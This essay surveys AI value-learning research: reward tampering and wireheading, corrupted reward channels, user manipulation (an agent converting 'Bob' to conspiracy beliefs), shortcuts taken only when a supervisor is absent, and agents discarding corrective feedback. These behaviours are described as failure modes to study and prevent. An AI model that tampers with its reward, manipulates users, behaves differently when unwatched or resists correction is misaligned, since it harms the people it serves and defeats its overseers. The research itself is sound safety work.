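One option is to let the agent respond to a person's preferences but not use them as a means to its goal. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) calls anything that needs this protection a delicate state. In its simplest example, a person stands on a short path, and the agent can either push the person into the river or take a longer way around. A plain reward maximizer pushes the person. The modified agent takes the longer way, because it evaluates its plans as though the person were still on the path and so gains nothing by pushing. The method resembles the counterfactual remedy, except that it holds the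 person's position or preferences, rather than the envelope's contents, at a baseline.

The choice of baseline then matters a great deal. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical system that can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob hates the idea at first and rates exposure at −100, but once exposed he becomes a believer and rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him whenever it has more than two steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first.

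Using Bob's initial preferences as the baseline prevents the conversion if he starts out as a skeptic, but if he starts out as a believer, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories indefinitely. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in, and illustrate it with a therapy chatbot that learns a client's wishes at the outset. If the client endorses unhealthy patterns of thought at that point, the chatbot may keep encouraging them, even though he would otherwise have come to question them.

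Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences should count, and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded influence that people would object to, and others were so cautious that the best action in many settings was to do nothing. The researchers also found that the same probabilities and ratings could describe influence that seems welcome. If the system introduced Bob to a kind of music that he disliked at first and came to love, instead of conspiracy theories, many people would approve. Designers therefore need something other than the mathematics of learning to distinguish the two cases.

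## Using reward as evidence about the goal

Dewey's formula needs evidence about the utility function, and the most convenient source would be reward itself. People would reward the agent as they do in reinforcement learning. The agent would treat each reward as evidence about a hidden utility function and try to maximize that function instead of the rewards themselves. If this worked, the driving examiner could keep using the dial to give rewards.

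Potapov and Rodionov (2013) noted in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* that Dewey had given only a general framework, without technical details of how to make it safe. In their view, value lies in states of the world rather than in rewards, so reward should only start the value learning. The agent would learn from early rewards which states are good, then pursue those states for their own sake.

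They tested this on a simple learning agent that passed through ten levels of five states each and then started again. Every move earned an ordinary reward between 0 and 1. At first the agent also received a "social" reward of −100 for one bad action. They then switched off the social reward and changed the ordinary rewards at random, so that the agent had to keep learning. In the first of three environments, the bad-state rate was then 30.2 percent for a standard reinforcement learner and 2.1 percent for an agent that added its remembered values to the new rewards. An agent that still received the social reward also had a rate of 2.1 percent. In the other two environments, remembering the values cut the rate from 78.4 to 8.9 percent and from 60 to 2.1 percent.

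The experiment suggests that an agent can retain what it was taught after the teacher's rewards stop. But those rewards were correct, and the agent could not tamper with them. Potapov and Rodionov also acknowledge that an agent cannot permanently settle its values while its model of the world is still changing. They propose teaching it in stages, as people teach children, with each stage drawing on values learned in the one before, but they do not prove that this is safe.

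### The reward behind the reward

Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that keeps learning from reward and might tamper with it. They describe the path from the goal to the agent's sensors in four steps, which a game of chess can illustrate:

- The true utility function $u^*$ scores states of the world. It gives 1 if the agent has won, −1 if it has lost and 0 otherwise, but the agent doesn't know this.
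- The inner reward $\check r=u^*(s)$ is the number that a judge announces on seeing the state $s$.
- The delusion function $d_s$ describes what the agent's sensors do to that number. Honest sensors leave it alone, while a jammed sensor might turn every number into 1. The condition of the sensors is part of the state $s$.
- The observed reward $r=d_s(\check r)$ is the number that reaches the agent.

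In this model, the agent takes one action, which leads to one state and one reward. It has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, is about what it will experience: $B(s\mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r\mid s)$ is the probability of observing reward $r$ in that state. The second, $C$, is about the goal and starts with a prior probability $C(u)$ for each utility function in the pool.

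Each candidate function also predicts a reward, since a judge with utility function $u$ would announce $u(s)$. The agent can therefore use Bayes's rule. When it observes $r$ in state $s$, it rules out every candidate that gives $s$ a different score, then rescales the rest:

$$C(u\mid s,r)=C(u)/C(r\mid s)\quad\text{if }u(s)=r,\qquad\text{and }0\text{ otherwise}$$

Here $C(r\mid s)$ is the total prior probability of the candidates that predict $r$. The rule takes the observed reward at face value, as if it were always the inner reward. The value of an action is then

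$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)$$

This is Dewey's value-learning formula, with $B$ supplying the predictions and $C(u\mid s,r)$ serving as the evidence rule.

### Why this agent still maximizes reward

The last sum in the formula averages the scores of the candidates that survive after the agent observes $r$. But a candidate survives only if it gives the state a score of exactly $r$, so the average must be $r$ too:

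$$\sum_u C(u\mid s,r)\,u(s)=r\qquad\text{and so}\qquad V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_r B(r\mid s)\,r$$

The right-hand side is the expected observed reward, so the agent makes the same choices as an ordinary reinforcement learner, even though it has a pool of candidate utility functions and uses Bayes's rule.

Everitt and Hutter give an example with two possible positions and two candidate functions, of which $u_1$ is correct:

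| Candidate | Prior probability | Score for a neutral position | Score if the agent loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 2/3 | 0 | −1 |
| $u_2$ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |

The agent can bring about either position, and can also jam its sensor so that it always shows 1. If it leaves the sensor alone and ends in the neutral position, it scores 0. If it loses on purpose and jams the sensor, it observes a reward of 1. Only $u_2$ gives 1 to a lost position, so this faked reward raises the probability of $u_2$ from one third to 1, and the agent gives itself a score of 1.

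The robot that served tea or coffee gained nothing from a faked reward only because its pool of candidate utility functions was so small. A large pool probably contains some function that assigns the highest utility to an outcome the agent can easily bring about, and under this evidence rule a faked reward will make that function look correct.

### Two predictions that have to agree

The agent's beliefs contain a sign that the evidence is faked. Before the agent loses with a jammed sensor, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, because the agent knows what the sensor will show. For a lost position, $C$ assigns a probability of only one third to a reward of 1 and two thirds to a reward of −1. The two predictions should match if the sensor were accurate.

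Everitt and Hutter turn this into a constraint. The agent may take an action only if, for every state $s$ that could result and every reward $r$,

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

Designers only need to be able to get two predictions from the agent. They don't have to list the actions that count as tampering or work out which part of a neural network represents a sensor's condition.

The proof that this removes the motive for wireheading is short. A candidate $u$ survives only if the agent observes the reward $u(s)$, which it expects with probability $B(u(s)\mid s)$. For a permitted action, the average probability that the agent will later give to $u$ is therefore

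$$B(u(s)\mid s)\times\frac{C(u)}{C(u(s)\mid s)}=C(u)$$

The two predictions cancel because the constraint makes them equal. The agent therefore cannot expect to shift its beliefs about the goal in either direction, which is closely related to Armstrong's conservation of expected ethics. Putting this result into the value formula gives

$$V(a)=\sum_s B(s\mid a)\sum_u C(u)\,u(s)$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective, so the agent gains nothing by altering it. In the chess example, the neutral position is still worth 0, but losing is now worth $\frac23\times(-1)+\frac13\times1=-\frac13$, so the agent avoids losing.

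The agent can still learn from rewards. If it lost with an honest sensor, it would observe −1 and become certain of $u_1$. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Deciding to look should not change one's belief about whether there is milk, but seeing the milk should.

They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, each combining one of five situations in the world with one of four sensor conditions: honest, reversed in sign, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. There were seven possible rewards, from −3 to 3, and ten candidate utility functions. The reinforcement learner always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent chose among permitted actions, which under most settings led only to states with honest sensors. Since both agents could pick any state, the simulation mainly checks that the algebra works.

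### What the constraint requires

The theorem covers an agent that acts once. Everitt and Hutter leave longer interactions as an open problem, although learning is most useful to an agent that will act again. They also assume at least one permitted action exists. Since the two predictions must match in every state that could occur, a small risk that a wire comes loose could be enough to forbid an action. They ask whether the predictions could instead be required to match only on average.

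A harder requirement is that $B$ and $C$ agree whenever the sensors are accurate. Suppose the chess program has read the rules and is sure that losing will bring a reward of −1. If $C$ still gives $u_1$ a probability of two thirds, the two predictions differ, and the constraint forbids a real loss as if it were tampering. It could forbid a real win for the same reason. The agent therefore has to update both $B$ and $C$ on what it learns about rewards.

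Everitt and Hutter suggest deriving $C$ from $B$, using a few states in which designers are certain that the sensors are accurate. In the example, one such state is enough if it is a lost position. If $B$ predicts −1 there with probability two thirds and 1 with probability one third, these must be the priors of $u_1$ and $u_2$. The neutral position would not help, because both candidates predict 0 there. With more candidates, the priors must satisfy a set of linear equations. In the simulation, two well-chosen states with accurate sensors were enough to recover the probabilities of all ten functions. It is unclear what to do if no prior over the candidates fits $B$ exactly.

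The constraint also permits some kinds of tampering. In the neutral position, both candidates predict a reward of 0, so the agent may jam its sensor at 0 or make it swap 1 and −1 without contradicting either prediction. Everitt and Hutter list these delusions as permitted in the lost position too, but their definition seems to exclude them there. A sensor stuck at 0 would show a reward that neither candidate predicts, and a swapped sensor would show 1 with probability two thirds instead of one third. The constraint would permit the swap in the lost position only if the two candidates were equally likely.

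The agent has no motive for such tampering, and Everitt and Hutter argue that it is unlikely to happen by accident. It could still do damage in a longer interaction, because an agent with a swapped sensor would learn the opposite of what its judge meant.

Another danger is that the pool of candidates may include a function that scores a state by the reward the agent observes there, even if the sensors have distorted it. This function fits every possible observation, so no reward can be evidence against it. It corresponds to the second hypothesis in Cohen's magic-box example, that reward is whatever the camera sees. Everitt and Hutter show that functions that ignore the condition of the sensors avoid this problem, and they suggest that a low prior probability might make the others harmless. Designers then have to exclude those other functions or give them little weight, because the rewards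 can't do it.

### A theory of how rewards go wrong

The unconstrained chess player failed because it treated a reward of 1 as the judge's verdict even though it had jammed the sensor itself. If it knew that a jammed sensor shows 1 whatever the judge announces, it would learn nothing from the reward. Its probabilities would stay at two thirds and one third, and losing with a jammed sensor would be worth $-\frac13$, so it would need no constraint. Everitt and Hutter considered this design but feared that specifying how each state distorts the reward would be too hard in most settings.

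Everitt and colleagues' later study of reward tampering explains why such an agent would not tamper with its evidence. It uses causal influence diagrams, in which arrows lead from causes to effects. An agent can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, one such chain runs through the program that calculates reward, so the learner may gain by changing that program.

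Everitt and colleagues compare this with "direct learning", in which the agent's reward depends on the user's actual preferences and feedback only provides information about them. No arrow leads from the agent's actions to the preferences. Feedback affects the reward only by informing the agent's later actions, so the agent's one reason to influence feedback is to make it more informative. This conclusion needs three assumptions:

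- Feedback affects the world only through what the agent does with it.
- Feedback carries no information about how the world works, apart from what the user wants.
- The user's preferences are not about the feedback itself. This rules out the candidate function that scores observed reward.

In the grid example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the agent's program mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the program, and the agent can also change what the program rewards by stepping on certain squares. An ordinary reinforcement learner changes the program so that it rewards both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. An agent that protects its current reward function avoids the user and collects rocks. A direct learner that knows it can trust the user goes to the user first, then collects diamonds.

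The direct learner needs a rule for how feedback depends on preferences, and the designers have to supply it, as with Dewey's evidence rule. Designers often assume that people act more or less rationally to get what they want, but Everitt and colleagues point out that this does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted. With the wrong rule, the agent may also dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative. Even with the right rule, its incentive to get better information could lead it to interrogate the user by force.

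The counterfactual remedy, in which the agent estimates what it would have learned by following a default policy, avoids part of this difficulty. The agent must predict how the user would have updated the program, and it may be able to learn how to do so by observing such updates.

### Rewards that are wrong by accident

In the cases so far, rewards have been wrong only because the agent tampered with them. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also considers ordinary faults. In one of its examples, water from the shower short-circuits a household robot's reward sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In the paper's model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward. The paper measures an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it gets than an agent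 that knew all the facts from the start.

Without assumptions about the corruption, observed rewards provide no evidence about the true rewards. For any set of true rewards, there is another possible world in which each true reward $x$ is replaced by $1-x$ and the corruption functions make the observed rewards the same. The robot therefore has no more reason to suspect that the reward for showering is corrupt than that the reward for baking cakes is. Because an agent cannot tell the two worlds apart, it behaves identically in both, and its average true rewards in them add up to 1. No agent's worst-case regret can therefore be less than half the highest possible.

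Everitt and colleagues then made the task easier by assuming that only a few states are corrupt, good states are common, and the agent can stay in any state. They proved that an agent can still do almost as badly as possible, whether it maximizes observed reward or uses it only as evidence about true reward.

Suppose ten states show rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and up to two of them are corrupt. The second agent visits them all and settles in the state its prior favors, say the one showing 1. The evidence also fits a world in which that state is really worth 0.1 and the state showing 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world the agent loses 0.9 on every step from then on. With $n$ such states, the loss per step is $1-1/n$. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

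This is a worst-case result. If faults struck states at random, the state that looked best would usually be a good one. But an agent looking for high rewards is drawn to states where a fault inflates the reward, as the robot is drawn to the shower. The result also doesn't contradict the no-wireheading theorem, whose application to learning assumes that sensors stay accurate unless the agent deliberately interferes with them. An agent with no motive to tamper can still be misled by a sensor that is already faulty.

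A second source of information about a state's reward helps an agent detect errors in the first. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes the reward for a state only while it is in that state, so it cannot detect when the observed reward is too high. Suppose there are two rooms, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one has a faulty sensor. A robot that sees 0 in the first room and 1 in the second can rule out only that the first is worth 1 and the second 0. If each room's sensor instead reports the value of both rooms, and the two reports agree, the robot can trust them, because they could be wrong only if both sensors were faulty.

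Everitt and colleagues generalize this. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, and the agent can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than $2q$ different states, it can learn all the true rewards, and its average regret falls to zero over time. The robot could ask someone in the kitchen what the shower is worth. The driving examiner could review recordings of past drives in an office, where the car's faulty sensors cannot affect the verdict. This keeps much of the convenience of reward, since the examiner still only has to judge, but it requires more than a dial in the car.

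If no second source is available, the agent can pursue high observed rewards less aggressively. Everitt and colleagues tested an agent that picks at random among all the states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, a method called quantilization. In a grid with four good squares worth 0.9 each and one corrupt square that showed 1 but was worth 0, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. At its best setting, the randomizing agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied widely between runs. With only one good square, its true reward was between 0.05 and 0.38. The method helps when good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones, but it does not identify the corrupt ones.

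### Screening rewards during training

*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) argues that when an agent exploits a badly specified reward, designers should specify the reward better, but when the agent tampers with the measurement, they need a design in which it cannot control its reward signal. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tried a single safeguard against both problems.

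Their agent has no pool of utility functions. It has a reward model, here a neural network that learns to predict the rewards it receives, and a value function, which estimates the total reward still to come. Together these represent what the agent currently values. Like many reinforcement learners, it stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. The safeguard decides which experiences enter the store:

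1. The agent compares each new reward with its reward model's prediction. If they are close, it stores the experience.
2. If they differ, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new experience and one without.
3. It scores the behavior of both copies using its present reward model and value function, which it holds fixed.
4. It stores the experience if the copy trained on it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and restarts the episode.

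In the Box Moving grid, the agent is supposed to push a box upward. A faulty square at the bottom gives a bonus of 5, and an ordinary learner keeps moving the box down to collect it. With the safeguard, the copy that trains on the bonus also learns to push the box down. The agent scores this behavior low by its present values, so it discards the experience. When Opryshko and colleagues put the bonus where collecting it did not interfere with the task, the agent accepted it.

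Suppose the agent's estimate of how well a copy serves the intended goal is never wrong by more than some $\varepsilon$, which is not guaranteed to be small. Its comparison of two copies can then be wrong by at most $2\varepsilon$, so it will reject any experience that would make the trained copy worse by more than $2\varepsilon$ and will never reject one that would make it better by more than $2\varepsilon$.

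Opryshko and colleagues tested the method on four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The robots were an arm, a four-legged "ant" and a running "cheetah", each with an added source of false reward, such as a hidden button or a sensor that malfunctions at high speed. The ordinary learners exploited the false rewards. In all seven tasks, the screened agents performed about as well as an "oracle" trained directly on the intended reward.

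Agents that stopped learning after their initial training did much worse on the robot tasks, so the later learning contributed to this success. Other agents kept learning but took all their rewards from a reward model frozen after initial training, with no screening. They matched the oracle in five of the seven tasks, so clean initial data was apparently enough for those five.

Screening made a clear difference in Absent Supervisor, a grid world with a shortcut that the designers never want the agent to take, but that loses it points only when a supervisor is present. Without screening, nine out of ten runs ended below the worst oracle run. Opryshko and colleagues also examined a common alternative, which is to penalize an agent for departing from behavior known to be safe. In Rocks and Diamonds, no penalty strength would have made the oracle's behavior score higher than both the safe behavior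 and the cheating.

The method therefore depends on clean initial data. For the grid worlds, Opryshko and colleagues built safe versions in which the agent could not cheat. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the false rewards. In Box Moving, 300 training steps in the safe version prevented cheating in every run, but without any such steps the method did no better than the ordinary learner. On the robot tasks, the method took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long to train as the ordinary learner.

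The agent also needs to predict what its copies would do to the world. In most tests it used the true simulator to make these predictions, although a learned model worked in Box Moving. In Tomato Watering, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered, much like Ring and Orseau's delusion box. The agent's method worked there only because the researchers gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. The method also became less reliable when the full environment looked different from the initial training environment.

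This screening protects whatever the agent learned first, including its mistakes. If the driving examiner starts penalizing the car for passing cyclists too closely, the car may discard the new penalties as suspected reward hacking. A car with a fixed utility function would resist the correction for the same reason. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated starting point "can entrench bad preferences".

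## What designers must still specify

A value learner uses evidence to judge between candidate utility functions, but its designers have to supply the candidates and decide what the evidence means. A commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* doubts that this is any easier than writing a utility function. People who fail to write down what they want propose to write it down using data instead, and the commenter expects them to run into the same problems. The commenter thinks "do what the data about people imply" is not a short instruction that brings in a great deal of detail, because somebody has to specify which part of the agent's model is the human, what to do when that person is inconsistent, and how actions or brain activity bear on goals. According to the commenter, these are not "objective facts about the universe that you can just learn".

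### Four designs compared

Everitt and Hutter compared the main designs by how easily people can control the agent, whether it avoids wireheading, and what its designers must specify about the goal:

| Design | Easy to control | Avoids wireheading | Designers must specify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner | Yes | No | Nothing |
| Agent with a fixed utility function | No | Yes | The utility function $u$ |
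| Value learner in general | Depends | Depends | The evidence rule, $P(u\mid\text{observation})$ |
| Constrained agent | Yes | Yes | The prior, $C(u)$ |

The constrained agent, their own design, learns from reward but may only take actions for which its two predictions of reward agree. They call an agent easy to control if people can direct it with rewards proportional to their satisfaction. A reinforcement learner needs no formula for the goal, but someone must keep supplying the right rewards for as long as it runs. The entries for value learners in general depend on the evidence rule, since a bad rule can turn a value learner back into a reward maximizer.

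The constrained agent seems to need much less than other value learners. Bayes's rule shows where the rest went:

$$P(u\mid\text{evidence})\;\propto\;C(u)\times P(\text{evidence}\mid u)$$

An evidence rule of this kind requires a prior over candidate utility functions and a statement of how likely each piece of evidence would be if a given candidate were right. Everitt and Hutter supply the second part by assuming a judge who announces exactly the true utility of every state. This assumption excludes judges who make mistakes, such as a driving examiner who overlooks a cyclist. Designers must also choose the pool of candidates that the prior covers, which the table does not include. Everitt and Hutter list this choice among their open questions.

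The same formula can handle other kinds of evidence. If the evidence is a person's actions, nobody has to give rewards, which Everitt and Hutter count as an advantage. The designers must instead specify how likely a person with a given utility function is to take each action.

### Many goals for one behavior

Inferring a person's goal from behavior is called inverse reinforcement learning because it reverses the usual task of finding good behavior for given rewards. The learner starts with behavior and looks for rewards that would explain it.

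In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell assumed that the observed behavior was optimal and worked out every reward function that would make it so. There are usually many such functions, a problem they called degeneracy. They always include the function that gives zero everywhere, since, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, every behavior is optimal when nothing earns any reward. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that most clearly favors the observed behavior over the alternatives. This rules out the zero function, but the criterion comes from the designers rather than from the behavior.

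More varied observations can remove some of the ambiguity. If the examiner always drives to work on the motorway, the reason might be speed or a dislike of traffic lights. Seeing which route the examiner takes when the motorway is closed would help to distinguish the two. In 2021, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed that such observations can resolve the ambiguity when a person chooses somewhat at random but takes better actions more often. It is enough to see the person pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different degrees of patience about future reward.

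A learner can also keep all the candidate reward functions and assign them probabilities. Ramachandran and Amir did this by combining prior knowledge with evidence from an expert's actions, which amounts to a working version of Dewey's pool, prior and evidence rule. But their method, like the others, must assume how the expert's actions depend on the rewards.

### A guest who always takes tea

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines what the learner can infer without that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function and a planner. The planner is a rule that turns any reward function into behavior, and it contains all of the person's skills and biases. The learner sees only the behavior and has to infer both the reward function and the planner.

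Suppose a guest can take tea or coffee and always takes tea. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | How the guest chooses | What a helpful robot would serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent | 1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the higher reward | Tea |
| Perverse | −1 | 0 | Takes the drink with the lower reward | Coffee |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Takes tea whatever the rewards are | Either |

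Each explanation predicts tea with certainty, so Bayes's rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged however many cups the guest takes. If the robot starts by giving each a probability of one third, serving tea is worth $\frac13\times1+\frac13\times(-1)+\frac13\times0=0$ and serving coffee is also worth 0, so the robot never gains a reason to bring tea.

Watching the guest in other situations does not help, because reversing both the rewards and the planner leaves behavior the same everywhere. Asking him does not help either, because answering is also an action, and the perverse guest says "tea" for the same reason that he takes it. Armstrong and Mindermann allow for all such evidence by assuming that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation.

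Armstrong and Mindermann prove that any reward function is compatible with any behavior, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behavior. A learner without further assumptions is therefore no better off than the household robot whose reward channel might be corrupt in any way. They compare this result to David Hume's argument that facts about what is cannot establish what ought to be.

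### Why simplicity does not help

When many hypotheses fit the same data, the usual remedy is to prefer simple ones, as AIXI does by halving a program's weight for each additional bit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this does not work here:

1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the behavior. Every explanation therefore contains a full description of the behavior, and none can be much shorter than the shortest such description.
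2. The strange explanations are hardly longer than that. "The guest gets a reward for doing whatever he does, and takes the highest reward" adds very little to a description of what he does.
3. A sensible explanation has to add much more, because it must separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation must include the size of every such bias.

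If the sensible explanation is 20 bits longer than a strange one, its prior weight is about a million times smaller. Later observations cannot change this ratio, because both explanations predict the same behavior. Even a learner that had found the sensible explanation could not use simplicity to choose between it and its opposite, because the two differ only by a minus sign in front of the planner and another in front of the rewards.

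The first two steps and the point about opposites hold for any computer language in which operations such as "take the highest" are short. The third step is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with evidence that judgments of rationality vary. For example, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior, and people disagree about the rational answer to some well-known choice problems. One could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single symbol, but one would first have to work out what that explanation is.

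### Assumptions about human error

People judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient to infer the rest.

In the drinks example, the designers need to know only that people usually choose what they like, not which drink the guest likes. Suppose they assign a probability of 0.98 to the competent explanation and 0.01 to each of the others. Serving tea is then worth $0.98-0.01=0.97$, and coffee is still worth 0. The same assumption works for other guests and other drinks, which saves the designers work.

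Systematic mistakes are harder to deal with. Many methods assume "noisy rationality", meaning that a person takes each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{value}}$. Under this assumption, a guest who takes tea nine times out of ten values it more than coffee by $\ln 9\approx2.2$, in units that depend on how noisy the choices are. Random slips cause no trouble, because the assumption already accounts for them. But if the guest prefers coffee and keeps pressing the tea button because its label is misleading, the method will assign a higher and higher probability to his preferring tea.

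One response is to learn people's biases along with their goals. Rohin Shah described this approach on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2020), using the example of people who discount the future more steeply than could plausibly be rational. To learn what someone is trying to do, a learner must also learn how that person goes about it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising first attempt, in which a flexible model of the planner starts as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational agent. The starting point serves as a normative assumption.

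*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the standard models of human behavior are wrong in most applications. Researchers can improve these models by adding detail by hand or learning them from data, but it helps to know how much improvement is needed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) works out exactly how much ambiguity about the reward remains under each of the most common models. It also gives necessary and sufficient conditions for how far a person's behavior can depart from a model before conclusions about the reward become wrong.

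These results make Armstrong and Mindermann's hope more precise. A learner can tolerate some error in the model, and ambiguity is harmless when all the remaining candidates favor the same plan. But to use these conditions, designers need to know something about how people depart from the model, and the argument about planners shows that they cannot learn this from behavior alone.

### Distinctions missing from the data

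Even if people avoid errors by thinking carefully before they label outcomes as good or bad, a system could still learn the wrong values from their labels. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) considers a system trained on real cases of happy people, rated high, and real cases of pointless suffering, rated low. The simplest generalization may be that human-shaped things that proclaim their happiness are valuable. A powerful system could then fill the world with animatronic figures that say they are happy.

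This can happen even if every label is correct. One candidate utility function might give high scores to happy people and another to whatever looks like happy people. If both give the same score to every example in the data, their relative probability stays where the prior put it. Soares recalls a well-known parable about a program trained to recognize photographs of tanks hidden among trees. The photographs with tanks were taken on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny one, so the program learned to recognize brightness instead. It did very well on test photographs from the same set but badly on new ones.

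Designers could add animatronic figures to the data with low ratings. But a system that searches for the highest-rated outcomes will tend to find another case the data doesn't cover, such as drugging people so that they look happy. Soares doubts that anyone could foresee all the relevant distinctions, and cites a real search that found one its designers had missed. Researchers used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillating circuit, and on the physical hardware the algorithm turned the tracks of the circuit board into a makeshift radio that picked up signals from nearby machines.

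A safer learner would notice what its data leave open and ask about it, but it would also have to ask about the right things. Soares imagines a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and doesn't ask whether brains matter until long after the programmers have lost interest. Taylor and colleagues (2016) listed detecting such gaps as the first of eight research topics, and sought guarantees as strong as ensuring that the system makes no significant mistakes after a certain period.

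Dewey's formula gives the agent some help in choosing what to ask. If the pool contains both the function that values people and the one that values figures, an answer about brains could change the agent's plans enormously, while an answer about the wind would change them very little. The agent therefore has more reason to ask about brains. But if no candidate in the pool distinguishes people from figures, the formula gives the agent no reason to ask that question.

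### Goals tied to a model of the world

A utility function can also lose its meaning when the agent learns more about the world. Soares gives the example of a system that programmers train to produce diamond. They use an atomic model of physics and label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, with a hand-written tool that finds the atoms in the system's model. When the system later adopts a better theory whose basic objects are protons, neutrons and electrons, the tool no longer finds any carbon atoms, so every plan scores zero under the new theory. Even if the system is 99.9999 percent sure of that theory, its choice of plan depends only on the remaining 0.0001 percent, and it will act as if carbon atoms were fundamental.

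Soares calls this problem ontology identification. With Hibbard's corporate server, designers had to find friendship in a model they hadn't built. Here they identified the right thing at the start, but the model then changed. Soares suggests that a learner could keep its training data and use it to work out again what the labels refer to whenever its model improves. A learner that still has the original examples of diamonds might recognize diamonds in the new theory, which it couldn't do with only a utility function over atoms. He considers this promising but far from a usable method.

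The concept of a diamond at least has a correct translation, since a nucleus with six protons is a carbon nucleus, but human concepts do not always have one. *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) gives an example from American law, which traditionally held that landowners controlled the space above their land to an indefinite height. After the airplane was invented, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld that decision in 1946. The new rule took little from landowners and made air travel possible. A learner that knew what landowners had preferred, but not why, could not have reached this compromise. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong says that a car in a new color is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change in the agent's model of the world, it may be very unclear how to extend an old concept.

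### Ambitious and narrow value learning

How much of this matters depends on what the agent is supposed to learn. Paul Christiano describes two extremes in Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*. An ambitious value learner learns a person's preferences over very long-term outcomes. If the person died tomorrow, it could keep pursuing their goals, and if humanity disappeared, it could rebuild the kind of civilization people would want. A narrow value learner learns a person's current goals, such as arranging an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a bug without introducing another.

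The ambitious version has to cover questions on which people are uncertain and inconsistent, such as how to balance their own welfare against that of others. Christiano doubts that there is always a single fact about what a person wants in such cases, and notes that it is unclear how to solve the problem even with unlimited computing power. *What is ambitious value learning?* also assumes unlimited data, so that the learner could even place a person in any simulated environment with false memories and observe the result. The argument about planners still applies, because it already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behavior. An agent meant to do better than people needs what Shah calls a mistake model, an account of which human actions are errors.

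Designers can specify much less for a narrow learner. According to *What is narrow value learning?*, the simplest form of narrow learning is imitation. A car that copies how the examiner drives does not have to separate the examiner's goals from the examiner's errors, so it doesn't matter that several explanations fit the examiner's driving. The car will also copy the errors, and it has no guidance for situations that the examiner never faced.

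Christiano raises the obvious objection that people will eventually want machines to make plans far better than their own, which requires more than correcting errors they can easily recognize. He nevertheless thinks that the narrow approach goes further than it first appears, for three reasons:

- Some of people's short-term goals are very general, such as staying in control of their AI systems, acquiring resources and understanding what they want. An agent could pursue these with all its ingenuity without knowing what the resources are ultimately for.
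- An agent might understand people well enough to help them deliberate with fewer errors. One could then define a good outcome as one that they would approve of after long deliberation.
- People with capable assistants can form and carry out very sophisticated plans, so helping them with each step may be enough.

The first reason depends on teaching the agent a reliable concept of control. This is still a specification problem, but people know much more about what it means to be in control of a machine than about what the distant future should be like. Christiano adds that the agent could keep asking questions as circumstances change, so its training data would not have to cover every situation in advance.

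### Whether there is one utility function to learn

A value learner can be unsure which utility function is right, but its formula assumes that one of them is. Sotala doubts that a utility function describes human values well. Economists treat preferences as black boxes that take in a situation and return a choice, which hides much of what matters. An addict may want a drug and also want not to want it. In one psychological test, children point at one of two trays, knowing that they will receive the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats anyway, and so receive two. A learner that relied on their choices would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. The brain also has distinct processes for wanting and liking, and people can want things they don't enjoy.

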